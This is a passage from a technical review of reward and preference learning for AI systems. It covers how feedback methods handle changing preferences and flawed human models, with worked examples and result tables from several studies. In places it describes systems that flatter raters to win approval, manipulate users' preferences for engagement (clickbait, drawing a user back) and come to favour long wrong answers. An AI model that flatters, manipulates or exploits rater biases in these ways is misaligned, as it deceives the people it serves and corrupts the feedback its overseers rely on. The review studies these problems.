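Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods resemble these objectives. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning add up clicks as they happen, which is like scoring by Bob's judgement at each moment. Chatbot developers ask raters to judge an answer after reading it. This is closer to using Bob's judgement at the end, and it rewards a chatbot for winning raters over by flattery.

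Learning a reward once and then optimising it relies on Bob's judgement at the start. This can lock in views that he would have outgrown, even though it seems safer. If Bob starts as a believer and later loses interest, the system will draw him back. Optimising a fixed reward can also push people away from the values it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he is.

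Limiting how far ahead the system plans solves only part of the problem. When Bob scores each moment, the system gains from converting him only if it plans at least three steps ahead. But a system that plans one step ahead will favour clickbait, because the loss of users' trust comes later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal allows an action plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. For Bob, this rule permits only inaction. It would also stop a system from helping someone who dreads exercise but would come to love it, if that person's scores were the same as Bob's. Many people would welcome the influence in that case, so a learner can't tell from the scores alone which influence is legitimate, even if it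 knows every reward function and exactly how each action changes them.

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms that found no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. The study could not capture slower effects, such as changes in what people choose to post.

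### Whether there is a reward to recover

Carroll and colleagues still assume that a person has a definite reward function at each moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as health, beauty and honesty. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then tries to weigh these judgements against each other before deciding. This weighing can fail, as when someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom finds neither option better, but doesn't find them equally good either. A reward function cannot represent this because it scores every option.

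If they are right, there is no clear distinction between changed choices and changed values. A feed full of fitness videos might make a viewer think about health when she chooses what to watch, while a feed full of comedy might not. Her preferences would differ between the two feeds even though she valued health and humour as much as before, and neither set of preferences would be the real one for a learner to find.

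Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore limit reward learning to narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade off their values. They want a general-purpose assistant to follow standards for its role that the people it affects could agree on. A good assistant would admit that some choices have no best answer, and would let a person's values develop without manipulating them. In their view, developers already do something like this when they ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which answer they personally like.

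A defender of structural models can accept much of this. The process that turns values into preferences is itself a structure, and researchers could try to estimate it. Hurwicz's definition also requires a relationship to stay the same only under the intervention in question. A shopper's trade-off between price and quality may well stay the same under a new page layout, even if ten years with a persuasive assistant would change it.

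Some apparent changes in values are changes in beliefs. Someone who stops buying a food after learning that it is unhealthy may care about health exactly as much as before, and a model with fixed values and changing beliefs can represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such models as a partial solution. They also recommend a structural assumption called resource rationality, which treats many mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. A learner that assumes this can give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. They suggest that this assumption may help separate what people want from the mistakes they make, which a preference for simple explanations failed to do.

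None of these replies helps when persuasion or habit changes the values themselves, because a better model of how Bob became a believer doesn't show whether to serve his old values or his new ones. Standards for an assistant's role do better here, since they needn't change whenever one user's values do. But a developer has to learn those standards from people's judgements, and needs a human model to interpret those judgements. Raters who don't check facts will mislead a learner about which answer is helpful, just as they did about which answer is better. And an assistant that talks to millions of people could gradually change their idea of what a good assistant does.

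## Methods that use structure without trusting it fully

Developers need a human model, but they don't have to trust all of it. Researchers have tried letting data override the model, dropping its least plausible part, testing whether it fits, and changing how people answer so that it fits better.

### Pulling a flexible model towards theory

Structural regularisation, which Mao and Zheng tested on simulated auctions and markets, starts from an economic theory and lets the data move the estimates away from it. The researcher fits the structural model to half of the data and uses it to generate artificial observations, which can cover conditions missing from the real data. Fitting a flexible statistical model $g$ to these observations gives the parameters $\hat\theta^{M}$ that $g$ would have if the theory were true. The researcher then fits $g$ to the other half of the real data, with a penalty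 for moving away from those parameters:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i \big(y_i - g(x_i;\theta)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\theta-\hat\theta^{M}\|^2$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the theory has no influence, and at very large $\lambda$ the data have none. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ by testing predictions on held-out data.

In the simplest linear case, each coefficient is a weighted average of the two estimates. If the estimate from the data alone is 4 and the theory implies 2, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives 3. If the data contain no information about a coefficient, it stays at the theory's value, so the theory matters most for conditions that nobody has observed. The method uses data less efficiently because each stage uses only half of the observations, but researchers can recover some of the lost efficiency by swapping the halves and averaging the results.

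The table shows the mean squared error of predictions outside the range of the training data. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Simulated people | Statistical model | Theory alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bidders whose valuations differ from the theory's | 595 | 161 | 13 |
| Bidders who depart from the best strategy | 19 | 98 | 818 |
| Firms that expect the future to resemble the present | 0.74 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
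| Firms that ignore the future | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.109 |

Mao and Zheng describe the combination as much more accurate than the statistical model, but it had the largest error in two of the three cases with irrational people. Its average prediction was closest to the truth even in those cases, but its predictions varied so much between simulated datasets that a researcher with only one dataset could easily have done worse by using it.

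The combination also no longer contains an estimate of anyone's preferences, and Mao and Zheng acknowledge that it can't be used to analyse welfare. It could forecast which road a commuter will take after a bridge closes, but not which road would be best for her, so it is more useful to a traffic planner than to an assistant choosing for her.

### Letting the data choose the error curve

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, replaces the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model with an unknown increasing function $\Phi$:

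$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \Phi\big(r(y_1)-r(y_0)\big)$$

Economists call this a single-index model, because the two answers affect the choice only through one number, the difference in their rewards.

Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and A beats C 80 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry can't fit all three rates, because under that model the first two imply that A beats C 84 percent of the time. The single-index model can fit them with equal reward gaps between A and B and between B and C, and a win rate of 80 percent for a gap twice as large. Because reward gaps must add up, enough varied comparisons determine the rewards up to an additive constant and a scale.

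The missing scale would normally matter in training, since doubling every reward pushes a chatbot further from its original behaviour. Kallus avoids this by fixing how far the chatbot may move. Under the standard form of that limit, the best chatbot $\pi$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original chatbot and $\beta$ is set by the limit. The left side can therefore stand in for the reward, and the method trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model.

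A learner that drops the logistic curve needs more comparisons. When raters chose at random 10 percent of the time, Bradley-Terry ranked an answer worth 2.8 above one worth 3. The answer worth 3 beat a reference answer 91 percent of the time. The answer worth 2.8 beat a third answer 77 percent of the time, and the third answer beat the reference equally often. Without a known curve, the learner can't tell from these figures which of the two misranked answers is better. It would also have to compare the answer worth 2.8 with the reference directly, where that answer wins 90 percent of the time, slightly less often than the answer worth 3.

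Kallus develops three versions of the method. The first fits the best increasing curve for each candidate chatbot. It converges to the right chatbot, but Kallus does not prove how fast. The second uses regression to estimate the curve in a way that keeps the effect of small errors on the chatbot second-order. The third ranks pairs of answers against other pairs instead of estimating the curve, but has a weaker guarantee. For one rich class of chatbots, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data with the regression version and about 4,000 times as much with the ranking version.

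In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus gradually distorted the logistic curve. At the greatest distortion, an answer better by 0.5 won only 51 percent of the time, down from 88 percent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that assumes Bradley-Terry, did well with the logistic curve but got worse as the distortion grew. The regression version did best throughout. Results were similar in an experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, although the ranking version was the most stable there. That experiment had only four runs and simulated its raters from another model's scores.

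The method still assumes that everyone shares one reward and that the same curve applies to every pair. Raters who pick the longer answer whenever they don't check the facts break the second assumption, because length affects their choices separately from reward. The long wrong answer wins 55 percent of comparisons with the short correct one, so the method gives it the higher reward, just as Bradley-Terry does. Kallus also considers letting the curve vary between pairs, as long as the better answer always wins at least half the time. Choices then generally show which answer is better, but not by how much. These raters violate even that condition, because the correct answer wins only 45 percent of the time.

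### Correcting errors in the estimated parts

van der Laan and colleagues keep the Boltzmann choice rule but let the reward and the environment take almost any form. A learner then has to estimate the person's choice probabilities and the transition probabilities with flexible models such as neural networks. Errors in these models carry over into the final answer. Debiased estimation reduces them by comparing the fitted models with what people actually did.

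A one-step decision shows the idea. Suppose a researcher wants to evaluate an alternative decision rule $\pi^*$ by the commuter's own standards, using the logarithms of her choice probabilities as rewards. The simple estimate averages $\sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\log\hat\pi(a|s)$ over situations, where $\hat\pi$ is the fitted model of her behaviour. The corrected estimate adds

$$\frac{\pi^*(A|s)}{\hat\pi(A|s)} - 1$$

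for each observed choice $A$. This term averages zero if the fitted model is right.

Suppose she takes a road half the time, the fitted model estimates 45 percent, and the alternative rule always takes that road. The true value is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$ and the simple estimate is $\log 0.45 = -0.799$, an error of 0.105. The correction averages $0.5/0.45 - 1 = 0.111$. Adding it brings the estimate to −0.687 and reduces the error to 0.006. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original error.

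For decisions with later consequences, a second correction deals with errors in the transition probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid and, in large samples, as narrow as the assumptions allow, provided the fitted models improve fast enough as data accumulate. But the correction divides by the estimated probability of each choice, so one observation of a road she takes once in 100 trips can count 100 times. This makes estimates noisy for rules that rely on rare actions. The theory also requires a known discount factor.

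None of this tests the Boltzmann rule. Debiased estimation would precisely recover the log-odds of −0.20 for the raters who check half the time, but the wrong answer would still score higher. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about collecting more scores from an automated judge that favours long responses.

### Learning how people plan

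A learner could instead try to infer people's biases from data. Mindermann and Armstrong's result shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well it works with a few modest assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and either that she is close to optimal or that the learner knows what she wanted in some of the tasks.

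The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces action probabilities. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward for each new task until the network's output matches the person's behaviour. If no rewards are known, the learner starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

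Shah and colleagues simulated 12 people moving around grids of 196 squares. The simulated people planned in six ways, including short-sightedly and overconfidently, each with and without random noise in the choices. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained using the inferred rewards.

| Model of the person | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
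| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning people's biases helps much less than replacing an exact planner with a network hurts. For a perfectly rational person, the exact planner obtained 98 percent of the maximum reward, against about 87 percent for the learned planners. But the learned planners did better across all 12 people because the exact planner failed badly with several of the noisy ones, so its advantage depended on people behaving almost as it assumed.

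The method depended on its starting point. When the planner and the rewards were trained together from a random start, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 3 percent of the maximum. Yet this version predicted the perfectly rational person's moves in new mazes 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version with a near-optimal start. This supports Christiano's warning about predictive accuracy.

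The method used 8,000 demonstrations per simulated person, and the version with known rewards was given the person's rewards for 7,000 of them. Few real people could supply that much data. People also use different rules of thumb for different tasks, so a model learned from how someone plans her drives may be wrong about how she plans her savings.

### Noticing that no reward fits

A less ambitious aim is to detect when the available rewards can't explain what someone is doing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's list of features doesn't include distance from the table, her push looks irrational under every reward it can represent.

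Most learners fix $\beta$, the person's assumed reliability. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate it together with the reward parameters $\theta$, updating a joint belief after each input $u$:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

If $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, meaning that none of the rewards the robot considers explains the person's input well, the robot has probably left out something she cares about, so it should learn less from her input. Experiments on a robot arm with seven joints showed this for both demonstrations and physical corrections.

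The check works for the commuter who knew only the city streets and a farm lane. The learner believed she was choosing among three routes and saw her take the slowest every day. Suppose it considers only rewards in which each minute of travel lowers her reward by 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that she would take the slowest route 19 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for someone choosing at random. After ten drives, the data favour random choice over the model by more than 300 to 1, which is a strong sign that the model is wrong.

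But the warning disappears if the learner also allows for the possibility that she enjoys each extra minute. Under that reward, the slowest route has a probability of 51 percent, and after ten drives the data favour that reward over random choice by about 66 to 1. Her choices now look sensible, so the learner concludes that she enjoys longer drives, which is the opposite of the truth.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When a robot can represent more rewards, a wrong one is more likely to explain any particular input, and the robot then needs more, and more varied, input to expose the mistake. A low $\beta$ is also ambiguous, because the person may simply be careless. Learning less is a reasonable first response in either case, but a robot that keeps ignoring someone's pushes isn't helping her, so it would eventually need to ask what she wants.

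### Getting people to answer as the model expects

Developers can also try to get people to answer the way the human model assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox et al., 2025) tested this with people who compared short paths through a delivery game. The researchers taught participants the game's rewards, then tried to get them to choose based on either each path's total reward or its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best available decisions.

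| Intervention | Target | Participants (intervention/control) | Did choices move towards the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity for each path | Total reward | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Display the quantity for each path | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to calculate it | Total reward | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to calculate it | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
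| Train people, then switch to a new game | Total reward | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No |
| Change the question | Total reward | 9/9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| Change the question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly |

Displaying the quantities had a clear effect, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training is more practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. The control group's choices were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.

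Closer agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward. After people learned to judge by total reward in the original game, the rewards inferred from their choices led to worse behaviour than the rewards inferred from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from such comparisons.

Changing the question is the easiest intervention, but its effects are the least predictable. To make people judge by total reward, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with random outcomes, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider both the reward so far and where the path ended, but the wording significantly moved choices towards the regret model.

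These interventions may change what is being measured. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are changing how people express a reward, not the reward itself. That claim is safe in their experiment, because they had told participants what everything was worth. Someone judging a chatbot hasn't been told this, and a new question may make them consider different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work that treats human feedback as a survey, whose wording helps shape the answers.

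A company could easily defend persuading its raters to check facts every time, because the correct answer would then win 90 percent of comparisons instead of 45, and most users would presumably approve. Asking raters which reply has the better immediate outcome is riskier, because it could teach a chatbot not to ask clarifying questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking more than one question. In a lottery, for example, judging by total reward shows that winning is better than losing, while judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

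### Reporting a range of rewards

When a developer can't remove an assumption or make it true, they can report every reward consistent with a plausible range of assumptions. Frauen and colleagues suggest this for preference data, using the terms sensitivity analysis and partial identification.

In the rater example, let $w$ be the share of comparisons that the short correct answer wins and $c$ the share in which raters check. Raters who don't check always pick the long wrong answer, so the correct answer's reward advantage is

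$$\Delta = \log\frac{w}{c-w}.$$

With $w = 0.45$, the answer depends on what the developer is willing to assume about $c$.

| How often raters check | Reward advantage of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Always | −0.20 |
| 80 to 100% of the time | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| 60 to 80% of the time | 0.25 to 1.10 |
| 50 to 100% of the time | −0.20 to 2.20 |
| Unknown | −0.20 to no upper limit |

Most of this width would remain however much data were collected. If raters check at least half the time, allowing two standard errors for sampling with 10,000 comparisons widens the range only to between −0.24 and 2.44. Pessimism about the reward therefore continues to matter here as data accumulate.

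A range can still support a decision. If the correct answer's advantage over the wrong one lies between −0.20 and 2.20, choosing the correct answer loses at most 0.20, while choosing the wrong one could lose 2.20. A developer who wants to limit the worst loss will choose the correct answer, even though the single Bradley-Terry estimate favours the wrong one.

Some questions have a definite answer even when the individual rewards don't. The commuter's drives showed only that her weights on tolls and river views sum to 0.5. Every pair of weights with that sum implies that she prefers a toll road with a view to an equally fast free road without one, but different pairs give different answers about a toll road with no view. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note the same problem with features of chatbot answers that always occur together.

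The range is only as reliable as the list of mistakes used to calculate it. The table assumes that careless raters favour long answers. If they might instead favour short ones, the range for raters who check at least 80 percent of the time extends from −0.79 to 0.25, and if they might check only half the time, it has no lower limit. The developer could find out which length careless raters favour by asking raters to compare a short answer with an equally good long one. If the two answers really are equally good and raters choose the long one 75 percent of the time, careless raters favour length and account for half of the choices.
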